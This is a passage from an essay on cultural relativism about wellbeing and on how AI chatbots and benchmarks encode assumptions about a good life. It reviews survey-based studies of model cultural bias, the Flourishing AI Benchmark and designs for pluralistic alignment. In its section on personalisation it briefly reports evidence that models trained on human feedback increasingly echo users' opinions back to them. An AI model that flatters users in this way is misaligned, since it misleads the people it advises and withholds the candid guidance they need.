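A relativist could accept all these figures and reply that small average differences can have large effects on how people live. Suppose people in two countries differ by half a standard deviation in how strongly they feel that adult children should live near their parents. Suppose also that people support a custom requiring this if their feeling is stronger than the midpoint between the two countries' averages. Then about 60% of people support the custom in one country and 40% in the other. Where supporters are the majority, employers may hire locally, builders may design houses for three generations, and the government may provide few care homes. A daughter in that country who wants to leave faces these obstacles even though the distributions of feeling in the two countries overlap by 80%.

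This is a good reason not to dismiss small differences between averages. But the majority's values could change the daughter's circumstances in this way without changing what is good for her in itself. If there are no care homes, moving away may leave her parents without help, which is a serious drawback whether she gives family harmony a weight of 0.3 or 0.7. A universalist can accept that the best choice for her depends on where she lives, just as they can accept that a warm coat does more good in Norway than in Kenya.

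Relativists would do better to look for evidence that people's culture predicts what benefits them, since people could have similar values everywhere but benefit differently from acting on them. Vogel and colleagues found evidence of this kind: religious people benefit more from being religious in religious countries, although the difference is small and may come from fitting in.

Another reply is that survey averages miss what members of a culture share. Two brothers may disagree about how much respect they owe their father, so a questionnaire would record variance within their country. But both know that sitting down before he does would insult him, which a visitor might not know. Almost everyone in a country may understand such gestures the same way, even if some care about them much more than others. Taras and colleagues studied only values, and they accept that country might be the best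 way to group people by language or customs.

This seems right, and it limits what universalists can conclude from the overlap between countries. A daughter who takes a job abroad is seen as growing up in some places and as abandoning her parents in others. She can reject the local view and still know that her parents will share it. An adviser would need to understand her culture to know what leaving would mean to her family, but would have to ask her how much that mattered to her.

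## What AI systems now assume about a good life

The woman who stayed with her parents could take her question to a chatbot instead of a careers adviser. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, programs that learn to produce text from enormous amounts of text. If most of that text comes from a few cultures, or if the companies that train the models reward a certain kind of answer, the advice may rest on an idea of a good life that she doesn't share. Researchers have looked for such ideas by giving language models social science surveys written for people, asking the models to guess how satisfied people are, and grading the models' advice.

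### Whose values the answers resemble

In the widely cited paper *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023), Tao, Viberg and colleagues put ten survey questions to five of OpenAI's GPT models, released between 2020 and 2024. The questions cover topics such as trust, religion, respect for authority and abortion. Social scientists use people's answers to place countries on a map with two axes. One runs from survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which include tolerance and concern for subjective wellbeing. The other runs from traditional to secular values. Tao and colleagues told each model to answer as an average human being, then placed it on the map with 107 countries and territories.

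All five models were closest to English-speaking and Protestant European countries. GPT-4o, the newest, was 0.20 units from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan. The models did poorly at their task of representing the average human being, who differs considerably from the average Finn.

But only one of the ten questions is about happiness. A model's answers about abortion and trust can match those of Finns even if the model has no particular assumption about whether adult children should live near their parents.

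Tao and colleagues also told the models to answer as an average person born and living in a particular country, such as Jordan, and measured how far the answers were from those of real people in that country.

| GPT-4o's distance from the country's real position | No country named | Country named |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all countries | 2.42 | 1.57 |
| Jordan | 4.10 | 0.36 |
| Finland | 0.20 | 2.43 |
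| Switzerland | 0.45 | 2.48 |
| Taiwan | 2.40 | 3.94 |

Naming a country in the prompt brought GPT-4o's answers closer to that country's values for 71% of countries, and GPT-4-turbo's for 81%. But it made GPT-4o much worse at representing Finland, whose values it had matched almost perfectly when no country was named. Possibly the model treats a country's name as a hint that the answer should be unusual, and so exaggerates.

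*Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) extends the test to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They too lean Western by default, and naming the country partly corrects this. Prompts optimised by a program often helped more, but they still failed for some countries. According to *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025), models place different countries' values close together, near the middle of almost every scale, while the countries' actual values differ much more. A model that has been told where a user lives may therefore still give advice suited to a rough global average.

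Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) ran the broadest recent test in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*. They put the same ten questions to twelve models, including four from China and one that its developers had trained further on Arabic text. All ten models that answered every question, including the four Chinese ones, landed on the self-expression side of the map. The Arabic model refused to answer the question about national pride, so it could not be placed on the map.

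Nguyen and Ahmad conclude that training data may explain less of the Western lean than Tao and colleagues supposed. That is possible, but Nguyen and Ahmad asked every question in English, which may have drawn out whatever the Chinese models had learned from English text. "Western" is also a loose description of the results. Two of the Chinese models were so secular that they scored above the top edge of the published map, while GPT-4o-mini and the French model Mistral-7B were on its traditional side. The models do share a lean towards self-expression. Nine of the twelve were small models with at most eight billion parameters (the numbers that a model adjusts in training), so these results are weak evidence about the most capable systems.

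### How answers change with language and wording

A user's language may matter as well as her country. Lu, Song and Zhang (2025), in *Cultural tendencies in generative AI*, gave psychological questionnaires to GPT and to ERNIE, a model from the Chinese company Baidu. Both models' answers were more interdependent and holistic (attentive to context and relationships between things) in Chinese, and more independent and analytic in English. If this carries over to advice, a bilingual woman who asks the same question in both languages might hear more about her parents in Chinese and more about her career in English.

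Sun and Wang (2025) dispute this interpretation in *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs*. Tao and colleagues also cite evidence from 14 countries that asking a model questions in the local language does not reliably produce answers that match national surveys. The two findings are compatible, since answers in Chinese could move in the expected direction and still be far from what people in China think.

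A more basic problem is that models often change their answers for trivial reasons. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave 180 opinion questions to five leading models of the time. They reversed the order of the answer options, or had the models reply with a number instead of words. These changes often shifted the answers by more than the standard deviation between countries. A researcher who listed "very important" first could therefore reach a different conclusion about a model's culture from one who listed it last.

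Khan and colleagues also told the models to answer like people from particular countries. On average, the models' answers differed from people's answers about six times as much as people's answers differed between countries. With optimised prompts, they still differed about twice as much. Brazilians' answers would therefore have been a better guide to what Nigerians think than the answers of a model told to respond like a Nigerian. This comparison may be somewhat harsh on the models, because one real Nigerian's answers would also be further from Nigeria's average than Brazil's average is.

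In another of their experiments, the format alone produced an apparent bias. Earlier research had found that GPT-4o valued human lives differently depending on nationality. When Khan and colleagues forced GPT-4o to choose between countries, it showed such preferences, but when they added a neutral option, it chose that option every time.

Nguyen and Ahmad measured the problem with a ratio:

noise-to-signal ratio = (variation between repeated runs + variation between rewordings) / variation between models

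In 49 of the 117 combinations of model and question, a model's answers varied more between runs and rewordings combined than different models' answers differed from each other. For the question about happiness, this was true of a third of the models. For example, if a model's answers vary by 0.3 points between runs and 0.5 between rewordings, while different models differ by 0.6, the noise is 0.8 / 0.6 = 1.33 times as large as the differences researchers are trying to detect. Switching from a neutral to a friendly or combative tone moved one model by 2.4 units on the map, more than half the distance between GPT-4o and Jordan.

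The figure of 49 depends on how Nguyen and Ahmad combine the two kinds of noise. Independent errors partly cancel, so statisticians usually add their squares and take the square root. In the example, that gives a combined noise of 0.58 instead of 0.8, and the ratio falls to 0.97. But Nguyen and Ahmad could not fully measure the variation between runs for the commercial models, so some of the ratios are too low.

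Language models can share a real tendency even if no model's exact position is reliable. The ratio compares noise with the differences between models, so it doesn't measure what they have in common. Several tests with different models have supported the claim that language models tend towards self-expression values. A claim that one model is "more Dutch" and another "more Swedish" is probably worthless.

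How any of this affects advice is much less clear, because people rarely ask chatbots to pick a number from 1 to 10. Bravansky, Trhlik and Barez (2025), in *Rethinking AI Cultural Alignment*, compared survey-style questions with open-ended tasks such as writing an editorial, and had GPT-4o respond as someone from the United States, China, Japan or India would. Its answers were somewhat closer to people's when it explained its reasoning first than when it only picked an option. In the open-ended tasks, 29% to 40% of its responses could not be classified as taking either side. A chatbot may lean clearly to one side on a questionnaire and still tell the woman only that both choices have merit.

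### Predicting how satisfied people are

A more direct test of what models assume about wellbeing is to have them predict people's life satisfaction. Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) did this in *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being*, using World Values Survey data on 64,000 people in 64 countries. They gave four models details such as each person's income, health, job and country.

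On the survey's ten-point scale, the models' predictions were off by an average of 1.57 to 1.80 points. Regression, a standard statistical method, was off by 1.37, but it had the advantage of learning from other people's answers to the same survey. Still, Pataranutaporn and colleagues point out that the models' extra error of up to 0.43 points is about as large as the effect of a major event such as losing a job.

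The models were particularly poor at predicting differences between countries. Among people in similar circumstances, average satisfaction varied from 2.1 points below the American level to 1.0 above it. The models' predictions mostly stayed within half a point of the American level, even though they were given the country where each person lived. They missed the high satisfaction of Mexicans, Colombians and Peruvians almost entirely, sometimes predicting that they were less satisfied than Americans. The differences between countries that remain among people in similar circumstances may come from culture, answering habits or conditions that the survey didn't cover.

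The four models also gave factors such as income nearly the same weight in every country. In the survey, extra income goes with a larger gain in satisfaction in less developed countries than in more developed ones. The models predicted about the same gain in both, which was too small for less developed countries and too large for more developed ones. Their predictions amount to a rather strict universalism about the causes of satisfaction, which the survey data contradict.

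When judging individuals, the models gave too little weight to a person's sense of freedom. They also underestimated the effect of income and exaggerated the harm done by unemployment and poor health, and three of the four overestimated the benefit of education. These mistakes do not follow the pattern one might expect from a Western bias, since a model with Western individualist assumptions would presumably exaggerate the importance of freedom.

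Pataranutaporn and colleagues suspect that the models rely on how people talk about a good life. People often describe education as a route to success, for instance, but it adds little to satisfaction once income and similar factors are taken into account. To test the idea, the researchers gave the models made-up research papers claiming that something absurd, such as hearing unicorn voices, raised or lowered satisfaction. Three of the four models then changed their predictions for other statements according to how closely the wording resembled the made-up claim. This shows that models can generalise from wording, but it is weaker evidence that their mistakes about education arise the same way.

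Errors were larger in poorer countries with less internet access, which Pataranutaporn and colleagues attribute to a shortage of text from those places. Part of the pattern may simply arise because every method, including regression, did worst with very dissatisfied people, and poor countries have more of them. But giving a model research findings from underrepresented countries improved its predictions substantially, so missing information is probably part of the problem. The four models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do better.

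### One target in practice

The Flourishing AI Benchmark is meant to help companies tell whether their chatbots give advice that supports wellbeing. Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues (2025) developed it in *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing*, under the direction of Gloo, a technology company. The benchmark is a standard test for comparing models, and it grades them all by a single account of a good life.

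That account has seven dimensions. Six come from the Global Flourishing Study and range from character to finances. Gloo added the seventh, faith and spirituality, citing research by the Barna Group, which studies religion, showing that people active in a church tend to flourish more. VanderWeele himself regards religious community as a pathway to flourishing, not one of its main components. Evidence that churchgoers do better supports his view at least as well as Gloo's, because it concerns what causes a good life.

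The benchmark has 1,229 questions. About seven in ten have a correct answer, and many of these come from existing tests of subjects such as anatomy, nutrition and philosophy. The rest ask for advice, such as how to tell if you are isolating yourself too much. Other language models, playing experts such as a financial professional, grade the answers to these. Each expert also grades answers to questions from other dimensions if it considers them relevant to its own. For example, if advice about retirement savings mentions talking to family, the relationships expert grades it too.

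Hilliard and colleagues combine the scores with a geometric mean, which is lower than the ordinary average when scores are uneven. With two dimensions, it is the square root of the product of the scores. A model that scores 50 on both gets √(50 × 50) = 50. A model that scores 80 and 20 has the same ordinary average but gets only √(80 × 20) = 40. If either score is zero, so is the result. The method works a little like a weak floor, because above zero a large enough gain in one dimension can still make up for a loss in another. It also gives all seven dimensions equal weight, so a 10% improvement in any of them raises the total by about 1.4%.

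These weights apply to a model's skill as an adviser, not to anyone's life. A chatbot could score well on all seven dimensions and still let the woman decide how much her career matters. But those dimensions determine what counts as good advice.

Hilliard and colleagues tested 28 models in 2025. OpenAI's o3 scored highest, with 72 out of 100, and no model reached the target of 90, which the researchers admit is somewhat arbitrary. The models did best on finances, where they averaged 81, and worst on faith, where they averaged 35. Without the faith dimension, on which it scored 43, o3's total would have been 78.

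Its low score for faith came from its advice on religious matters, which scored 43, and its treatment of faith in answers to other questions, which scored only 25. It did much better on factual questions about religion, scoring 74. People with different ideas of a good life disagree about whether a chatbot should bring up faith when someone asks about something else.

Hilliard and colleagues acknowledge that the dimensions and their relative importance may vary between cultures and individuals. They also note that the grading models learned mostly from English text and may misinterpret ideas of flourishing from other cultures. Some of the questions are also specific to one culture. One describes someone who spends a whole work shift on the phone to their mother and someone else who helps a friend escape from prison, and asks which did something clearly wrong by "ordinary moral standards in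 the US as of 2020".

The benchmark also can't show whether anyone's life goes better, because Hilliard and colleagues graded single answers and did not follow the people who might act on them. One of the grading models came from OpenAI, as did the top-scoring model, and the researchers plan to investigate whether this affected the scores.

Later results show that scores depend heavily on the choice of questions. After a panel of experts complained of culturally narrow assumptions and too many factual questions, the benchmark's developers cut the set to 807 questions. The 20 models they tested on it in December 2025 averaged 78. Two versions of xAI's Grok scored highest, at 85. OpenAI's o3 got 84, twelve points more than before, so the rise in scores reflects changes to the test more than progress in AI. The average for faith was now 79, so the models in the first test were probably not as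 bad at the subject as their scores suggested.

### The same answers by Christian standards

*Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing* (Skytland, Parsons and colleagues, 2026) reports the December results and a second set of grades. For the second set, Gloo's researchers kept the questions and the seven dimensions but had the grading models play Christian experts and look for agreement with beliefs that Catholic, Orthodox and Protestant Christians share. Every model's overall score fell by 10 to 22 points, and the average dropped from 78 to 61.

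| Dimension | Points lost under Christian standards | Average by Christian standards | Average by general standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 5 | 75 | 80 |
| Character | 10 | 56 | 66 |
| Relationships | 11 | 73 | 84 |
| Finances | 16 | 67 | 83 |
| Meaning | 19 | 55 | 74 |
| Happiness | 21 | 61 | 82 |
| Faith | 31 | 48 | 79 |

One example is a person struggling to forgive a close friend. AI systems typically recommend journaling, therapy and time, and explain that letting go of resentment mostly benefits the person who forgives. This advice scores poorly by Christian standards because it treats forgiveness as a way of coping. A better answer by those standards would say that people should forgive as God has forgiven them, and suggest prayer or a talk with a pastor.

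Skytland and colleagues call the models' usual approach "procedural secularism", meaning that the models avoid religious commitments, put individual autonomy and subjective wellbeing first, and use the language of therapy. Christopher found something similar in American psychology. If Skytland and colleagues are right, a chatbot would tend to treat the woman's duty to her parents as one preference to weigh against her others.

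The lower scores are partly a result of the method, though. The questions in their examples don't mention the user's religion, and a chatbot that answered everyone with Scripture would serve many people badly. Scores would probably also fall if the graders were Buddhists or Confucians looking for their own teachings. Skytland and colleagues accept that they measure agreement with one tradition, not correctness. Their results still show that the general standards aren't neutral, since the same answer about forgiveness can be good advice on one account of a good life and shallow on another.

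The size of the drop varies, consistent with the earlier evidence about needs and ideals. Christian and general standards nearly agree about health, which Doyal and Gough consider a need everyone has, but differ much more about happiness and meaning. A model's country of origin was a poor predictor of how Christian its answers seemed. Qwen3, a Chinese model, scored highest by Christian standards, at 70.

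Skytland and colleagues did not test how models answer when told to take a Christian perspective. They note that models can produce religious advice on request, so a believer who mentions her faith may already get answers that suit her better. But in the experiments with countries, naming a country sometimes made the answers less accurate, so mentioning a faith may not always help.

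## One target, personal targets or cultural targets for AI

A company that wants its chatbot to support wellbeing has to decide whose account of a good life the chatbot will apply. A chatbot with a single target applies one account to every user. A chatbot with a personalised target uses each user's own account. A chatbot with a culturally parameterised target uses the same components of wellbeing for everyone but weights them according to the user's culture.

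The choice of target can change the advice. Suppose Mina faces the same decision as the woman who stayed with her parents. The job abroad again scores 8 out of 10 for satisfaction and 5 for family harmony, and staying near her ageing parents scores 6 and 8. On average, people in her country give satisfaction a weight of 0.4 and harmony 0.6, but Mina gives them 0.7 and 0.3.

| Target | Weight of satisfaction | Taking the job | Staying | Better option |
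|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single, satisfaction only | 1.0 | 8.0 | 6.0 | Taking the job |
| Single, equal weights | 0.5 | 6.5 | 7.0 | Staying |
| Personalised | 0.7 | 7.1 | 6.6 | Taking the job |
| Culturally parameterised | 0.4 | 6.2 | 7.2 | Staying |

This problem can arise even if a chatbot calculates nothing. If its answer starts with the salary and mentions her parents in the last line, it has in effect given satisfaction more weight.

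### One target for everyone

To build a single target, a company writes down one list of the components of a good life, rewards answers that serve them, and tests every model on the same questions, as the Flourishing AI Benchmark does. Outsiders can read the list, repeat the test and point out failures. A personalised system is harder to audit, because an answer that looks wrong may be what the user wanted.

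A single target can also protect people whose surroundings deny them something they need. Suppose a 14-year-old girl writes that her family is taking her out of school, and asks how to stop feeling sad about it. Everyone around her thinks schooling is wasted on girls, and she half agrees. A system that valued education only as much as she does, or as her region does, would help her get used to the idea. A system that counted education as important for everyone would also explain what she would lose and who might help her stay.

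The danger is that the list expresses one culture's ideal. According to *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), more than a billion people use standalone AI systems each month, so a mistake in the list would reach many of them. *Culture in the Code* (Schmer-Galunder, 2026) compares the risk to German scientific forestry. Eighteenth-century foresters planted timber trees at regular intervals, which made forests easier to measure and increased production. But they also cleared the undergrowth, and over several generations the soil deteriorated and the trees became more vulnerable to disease and storms. The comparison is a good warning that damage can stay hidden while the chosen measure improves, but it is not evidence that chatbots are making people's ideals more alike. It is also limited because people can ignore a chatbot's advice if they dislike it.

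Developers may also end up with something like a single target without choosing one. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) explains that the usual training method adjusts a model towards the answers people prefer on average, and so treats disagreement as noise. The paper presents evidence that models may reflect the spread of human opinion less well after this training than before.

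Mina would get opposite advice under the two single targets in the table. Someone at the company chose between them, and unless the company publishes the weights, she can't know that this choice changed the advice she got.

### A target taken from the user

A personalised system can ask Mina about her priorities, or infer them from her ratings of its answers or from past conversations. She will have to live with the decision, which is a good reason to use her weights. Her weights are also far more informative about her than her country's average, because people within a country differ so much.

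*Positive Alignment* and an earlier paper, *Personalisation within bounds* (2023), defend this kind of control. The earlier paper acknowledges that it may seem odd to expect autonomy from personalised technology, because people often accuse recommendation systems of undermining it. Whether users gain autonomy depends on how much power they have over the system and whether they give up their data freely.

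It is hard to know which of Mina's statements to rely on. After a quarrel with her mother, she might write as if her family hardly mattered, and feel differently a week later. A system that learns from whatever pleases her at the time will tend to agree with her both times. *Personalisation within bounds* cites evidence that larger models trained on human feedback increasingly repeat users' opinions back to them. Laukkonen and colleagues hope that systems with long memories could put a user's lasting projects ahead of her impulses. But then the system or its developer has to decide which of her wishes are impulses, and she may disagree.

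Personalisation can also entrench adaptive preferences. The girl who half believes that school is wasted on her will show little interest in it, so a personalised system may stop mentioning it. She then has no chance to show that she has changed her mind. Recommendation systems already have this problem, because people can rate only what they see, and their past choices determine what they see next.

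If the system infers Mina's values instead of asking, it may get them wrong. *Personalisation within bounds* describes a project in which researchers used a language model to build numerical profiles of people's values, and took the remark "I miss my mum" as a sign that the speaker valued benevolence. But Mina may miss her mother badly and still want to go.

To infer more accurately what matters to a person, an AI system needs more intimate data. To estimate how much a user's family matters to her, it might store years of messages about quarrels, money and her father's health. A security breach would expose her parents as well as her, though they never agreed to have their information stored. It is also unclear how she could enforce her right under European law to have a company delete her data once a model has been trained on it.

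The paper therefore argues for limits on which aspects of a system's behaviour users may change and how far they may change them. Users might have complete freedom over tone, some freedom over political outlook, and none over a minimum standard of safety on matters such as child abuse. The limits can forbid some behaviour, such as producing hate speech, and require other behaviour, such as presenting several viewpoints on a contentious topic. The paper accepts that setting these limits means making contentious value judgements. A personalised target with limits therefore still contains a small single target that somebody other than the user has chosen.

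### A target set by culture

A culturally parameterised system asks or guesses which culture a user belongs to and looks up that culture's weights, perhaps from surveys. This is most useful when the user has said very little. When asked what a wedding looks like, one early system gave mainly Western and American examples, which would be a poor start for a couple in Jakarta. If Mina's first message is one line about a job offer, a system that had her country on record would at least ask about her parents.

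The local average may be quite a good guess. If weights in Mina's country follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.15, staying would be better for about 91% of people with her two options, though not for Mina. But an average as low as 0.4 would be unusual, given how little countries seem to differ, and the guess would be wrong more often in a more typical country.

An average can also misrepresent the groups within a country. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, give an abstract example that fits Mina's case well. Suppose half the population are parents, 80% of whom think daughters should stay nearby, and half are daughters, 20% of whom think so. The national figure is 50%. A model that swapped the two groups' opinions would still match that figure, but it would be wrong by 60 percentage points about each group.

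Even a model with accurate figures would side with the majority if it treated the average as what is good for Mina. When a model knows only a user's country, it may exaggerate, as GPT-4o seemed to do in the experiments with country names. Sorensen and colleagues warn that broad categories can reduce people to stereotypes.

### Critics of measuring culture by survey

Some critics object to looking up a culture's values at all. Orlowski, Norhashim and Koh (2025) complain in *Too Much Alignment; Not Enough Culture* that developers reduce culture to facts, such as that Singaporeans value being on time, and use nationality or religion as a stand-in for it. They want AI systems to produce something closer to what the anthropologist Clifford Geertz called thick description, an account of what an act means to the people involved. Such an account would distinguish a wink from a twitch, which is the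 same movement but carries no message. Likewise, Mina's parents might see her job abroad as a success to boast about or as a public sign that she has abandoned them, and she couldn't tell which from a survey average.

Orlowski and colleagues conclude that only a particular answer to a particular person can be culturally aligned, not a model in general, because the answer's meaning depends on what that person asked and why. If they are right, we can learn little about how well a chatbot would advise a Jordanian from its high score for matching Jordanian survey answers.

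Schmer-Galunder doubts that researchers can infer people's values from their behaviour. She uses Geertz's study of cockfights in Bali, where men staked much of a year's income at even odds on a bird that was likely to lose. They were showing loyalty to their allies and saving face, but to an outsider they looked like very bad gamblers. She asks why machine learning researchers should have the authority to interpret other people's values. Anthropologists spend one to three years living among people to understand them, but she concedes that this is impractical for AI. She also concedes that anthropologists long imposed outside categories on people in the service of colonial governments.

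Kommers, Antoniak and colleagues (2025), in *Meaning Is Not A Metric*, are more hopeful. Large institutions have relied on numbers because nobody could read millions of detailed accounts of people's lives, and they think language models could now help read them. Someone who shares Schmer-Galunder's doubts might reply that a model which has learned only from surface signals will give longer descriptions that are still thin. Kommers and colleagues also point out that individuals may accept or reject the pattern of meaning their culture offers. So even an excellent account of Mina's country would not show whether she accepts its pattern.

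Bravansky and colleagues suggest that developers should find out which values matter for each use, such as therapy or education, and let users shape how they interact with the system. Their experiment offers only limited support for this, since it used one model and 72 questions with two possible answers each.

The critics are convincing about what surveys leave out, but less helpful to a developer who has to decide whether a new version gives better advice than the old one. Orlowski and colleagues recommend feedback from culturally diverse users and ethnographic studies of real conversations. These methods would be slower than a benchmark but come closer to what matters.

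### When a government sets the values

A government can also decide what its country's values are. According to Laukkonen and colleagues, Chinese law requires generative AI and recommendation systems to align with core socialist values that the Communist Party sets. Researchers have built collections of rules and tests of values to help companies comply.

The values in such a target come from a ruling party and not from a study of what people in China care about, though the target may look culturally parameterised because it differs from the one used elsewhere. The party's values and the public's might overlap a good deal. If they don't, a user who disagrees with the official values has no survey to cite and may not be able to choose a different system. The requirement doesn't seem to determine all the values a model expresses, since the four Chinese models that Nguyen and Ahmad tested leaned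 towards self-expression values, as the other models they tested did.

Laukkonen and colleagues contrast this approach with the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's view that AI in liberal democracies should preserve people's freedom to choose and help them overcome biases and gaps in their knowledge. Sunstein's view isn't neutral either, because it gives individual choice special weight. But it lets Mina decide that harmony matters more to her, whereas a state that put family duty first might not let her decide the opposite.

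### Three kinds of pluralism

Researchers in pluralistic alignment want AI systems to reflect people's disagreements instead of averaging them away. Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three ways to do this. They name the first after the "Overton window", the range of ideas the public considers acceptable.

| Kind of pluralism | What the model does | What this could mean for people in Mina's position |
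|---|---|---|
| Overton | Presents all the reasonable answers | It sets out the case for leaving, for staying, and for a compromise such as a two-year contract |
| Steerable | Answers faithfully from a perspective that someone specifies | It answers as a Confucian teacher would, or from Mina's own priorities |
| Distributional | Gives each answer as often as a chosen population does | If 70% of the population would say "stay", it recommends staying 70% of the time |

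Distributional pluralism would be a strange way to give advice, since the advice Mina got would depend on chance. Sorensen and colleagues recommend it for tasks such as testing a survey on simulated respondents. They note that it makes a model express common opinions more often, even when those opinions are harmful.

Overton pluralism suits advice better, but somebody has to decide which answers are reasonable. Under Sorensen and colleagues' definition, an answer can qualify because some evidence supports it or because much of the population agrees with it. In a town that expects widows to live in seclusion, seclusion would therefore count as reasonable unless someone added a further restriction, which the definition allows. A model that always presents several sides can also make a weak position look as strong as a good one.

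*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) puts both personalised and cultural targets under steerable pluralism. Wu and Bodhwani prefer to keep personalisation separate. A system that represents the disagreements in Mina's country well may still give her unsuitable advice, and even perfect predictions of her preferences don't ensure that it represents those disagreements well.

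Several teams have since built pluralistic systems. In Modular Pluralism, a general model works with small models that each represent one community, and developers can add a community without retraining the general model. But the design requires another model to combine the answers into one summary. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes how to train a single small model to present the range of views on its own.

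Wu and Bodhwani reviewed 70 works in and around the field. Only 29 had both a clear pluralistic aim and data from real people to check it against. Some pursued more than one aim or studied more than one kind of group, so the 29 works produced 38 entries: 18 for distributional pluralism, 16 for steerable and four for Overton. All four Overton entries concerned a general population. They found none that tested whether a model covers the range of views within a particular country or subgroup.

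Researchers have often tested whether a model can answer like people from a given country, but hardly ever whether it can explain what those people disagree about. Mina already knows what most people around her think, so she might learn more from hearing how other daughters in her country have justified leaving, or have come to regret it.

All this work is also about representing opinions. A model could reproduce the views of everyone in Mina's country without anyone having checked whether its advice makes users' lives go better.

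### What people want from AI

People may also want different things from the adviser itself. In *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI*, Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024) surveyed 127 European Americans, 105 African Americans and 116 Chinese people. The team included Markus and Tsai, who did much of the research on the interdependent self and ideal affect. Each participant read about one of six imaginary future systems, such as an AI that manages people's health and wellbeing, then rated from 1 to 5 how important it was for people to control the AI and to feel connected with it.

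Chinese participants rated connection 1.2 points higher than European Americans did, and they rated control about half a point lower. African Americans were in between on both, though their control ratings did not differ reliably from European Americans'. Participants also chose between pairs of descriptions of their ideal AI.

| Share who chose this for their ideal AI | European American | African American | Chinese |
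|---|---|---|---|
| It has feelings and emotions | 24% | 44% | 82% |
| It has autonomy | 28% | 48% | 76% |
| It needs care from people as well as giving it | 17% | 31% | 59% |
| It interacts with people on its own terms | 20% | 20% | 52% |

These are large differences. Cultural group accounted for 17% of the variance in how much people wanted connection, but only 5% of the variance in how much they wanted control. The average rating for control across all participants was 4.01, which implies a Chinese average of about 3.7. So Chinese participants also thought control was fairly important.

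The groups differed in more than culture. The Chinese participants, whom Ge and colleagues recruited in Beijing, were 70% male and younger on average than the Americans. The researchers also combined the answers about all six systems, so the results don't show whether people feel differently about an AI that manages their wellbeing than about one that runs a factory.

If the findings hold up, they complicate the case for personalised targets. A system that asks Mina to set her own weights and then follows them suits people who want a tool they control. Others might prefer an adviser that takes the initiative and offers a view about her parents. But they could choose such an adviser for themselves, which is a reason to let users decide how much guidance they get as well as what it aims at.

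### The proposal in *Positive Alignment*

*Positive Alignment* (May 2026) combines elements of all three designs. Its authors include people at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, writing in a personal capacity. They argue that developers have concentrated on preventing harm, and that a system can follow every safety rule and still be a poor adviser. They want AI to actively support flourishing without imposing one idea of it.

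Laukkonen and colleagues suggest that organisations could base their AI systems on values that recur across many cultures: bodily and psychological safety, relationships, agency, making sense of one's life, and taking part in a moral community. This resembles a short version of Nussbaum's list and has the same weakness. Laukkonen and colleagues admit that not everyone accepts these values, and that people who do may interpret them very differently.

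They leave the rest to users and communities. Their test for paternalism is whether the user has authorised the guidance. If Mina asks a system to hold her to her long-term plans when she is upset, it may remind her of them after a quarrel. If a company decides on its own that family harmony would be better for her and steers her towards it, that is imposition, even if the company is right. They leave open when a system may resist a user's stated wishes without her permission.

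They also want many centres of oversight instead of a few laboratories. Communities could write their own rules for a shared model, citizens' assemblies could help draft its principles, and governments could license independent auditors. In one of their examples, a parent buys a homeschooling package of values from an educational charity and adds it to a general model.

The example also shows a danger, because the child has to live with a package the parent chose. The family of the 14-year-old girl could choose one that never mentioned secondary school. Laukkonen and colleagues want groups to be able to leave a shared system and set up their own version, but a girl whose father pays for the phone can't easily leave the one he chose. Moving decisions from a company to a community helps her only if the community listens to her. Sellers in a market for values also have to make money, and flattering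 packages might sell well.

They admit that their own position isn't neutral, writing that "we cannot maintain a view from nowhere". They expect many people to find any given choice of values less than ideal, and some to find it harmful. They would favour values that at least leave room for liberty and pluralism, so a community that forbids its members to question its ways could not have everything it wanted. I think few universalists would object to that, but a strict relativist would see it as liberalism that allows some local variation.

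Most of these proposals are untested. Laukkonen and colleagues point out that researchers would have to follow people over time to learn whether an AI system helps them grow or makes them dependent. All three designs would need this kind of long-term study.

### Common floors, cultural defaults and personal revision

A developer could combine the designs by setting the same minimum standards for everyone, using a cultural default for anything beyond them, and letting each user change that default.

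For Mina, the system would first check whether either option would take her below a floor. If the employer abroad kept its workers' passports, for example, no salary would make up for that. If both options passed, the system would ask who would look after her parents and how they would feel about her going, since family matters a great deal to most people in her country. If she said her own satisfaction mattered more to her, the system would use her weight of 0.7, and the job would score higher.

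How quickly the default should give way to Mina's answers is less obvious. A statistician might treat her country's average and her answers as separate pieces of evidence about her true weight. If one answer from her is as uncertain as the guess from her country, the best estimate is halfway between 0.4 and 0.7, or 0.55. Since staying is better for anyone whose weight is below 0.6, the system would still favour staying. After two independent answers of 0.7, the estimate would be exactly 0.6, and the system would favour the job only after a third.

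This may be a sensible way to predict what Mina will say next week, because one answer could reflect a passing mood. But if the system uses it to advise her, her compatriots outvote her twice. The default would do less harm if the system used it only to choose what to ask her. The system could drop the default once she had thought about the questions and answered them. It could also show her that the better option changes at 0.6, so she could consider how sure she was.

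The system should consider her parents' needs separately. If her father could not safely live alone, it should raise this no matter how little weight she gave to harmony. But it should present this as a moral question about what she might owe him, not as part of her own wellbeing.

Floors should limit what the system does, not how users live. A nun may choose to fast, and a system that refused to discuss it would treat her as incapable of deciding. *Personalisation within bounds* distinguishes restrictions from requirements. Without forcing the girl of 14 to do anything, a restriction would stop the system from persuading her to give up school, and a requirement would make it mention what she could lose and where to find help.

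The hardest question is who should set the floors. Companies could do it most easily because they already control the systems, but nobody elected them, and their floors would again be a single target, though a smaller one. An elected government has a better claim to decide for its citizens, but some governments themselves keep girls out of school.

Public deliberation is another option. The Collective Intelligence Project, working with Anthropic, recruited about a thousand demographically representative people to draft principles for a language model. According to Laukkonen and colleagues, the resulting model showed less social bias and did as well on standard tests. This suggests that developers can use public input without making their models less capable. But a sample represents only the population it comes from, and a majority may set a low minimum standard of well-being for people it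 looks down on.

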